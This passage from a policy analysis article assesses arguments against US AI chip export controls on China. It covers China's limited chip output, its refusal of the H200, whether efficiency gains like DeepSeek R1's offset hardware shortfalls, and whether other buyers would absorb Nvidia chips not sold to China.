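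But a larger share of the market doesn't necessarily mean more chips. If imports stopped, the domestic share would reach 100% even without any increase in Chinese production. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Production is limited by manufacturing capacity, which more customers don't quickly increase. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

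Beijing's block on the H200 also weakens the objection. The United States offered to sell the chips, and China turned them away to protect its own industry, so selling more wouldn't necessarily slow that industry down. The controls probably do speed up Chinese chipmaking somewhat, but the industry is currently too small to replace the chips they block. The consultant Paul Triolo told Lin that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

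### Can efficiency make up for the chips?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that changes in the technology have made the controls' focus on hardware outdated. Somala pointed out that if China had one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but used it 30 times as efficiently, it could run twice as much inference. Somala based the efficiency figure on DeepSeek's R1, which cost about 27 times less to use than OpenAI's o1.

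That ratio matches the two models' list prices, so it includes OpenAI's profit margin and overstates the difference in efficiency. Such an advantage also tends not to last. DeepSeek published the method that cut its models' memory needs, so American developers can use it too. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect labs with few chips to find such methods faster than labs with more chips, which can run more experiments.

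Efficiency gains don't cancel the effect of chip export controls. If Chinese models become twice as efficient, each chip China can't get would have done twice as much work. The argument that efficiency defeats controls is stronger for simple routine work, which needs so few chips that no realistic control would prevent it.

### Who buys the chips instead?

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists the cost to American companies as one of the problems with export controls, and Huang says Nvidia has lost its Chinese market because of them. The Institute for Progress replied in 2025 that Nvidia was short of manufacturing capacity, not customers, so other buyers would take any chips that didn't go to China. This still seems right for new chips, since 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon doesn't expect to have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next.

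It is less clearly right for data centers that companies have already built for Chinese customers. Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, and the spare capacity in Southeast Asia suggests that finding new tenants takes time. Losing Chinese customers would also hurt Nvidia more if the chip shortage ended.

The reply also doesn't address Huang's concern about developers. DeepSeek is already moving its software from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's, and once it finishes, it will have less reason to go back, even if the United States lifts the controls.
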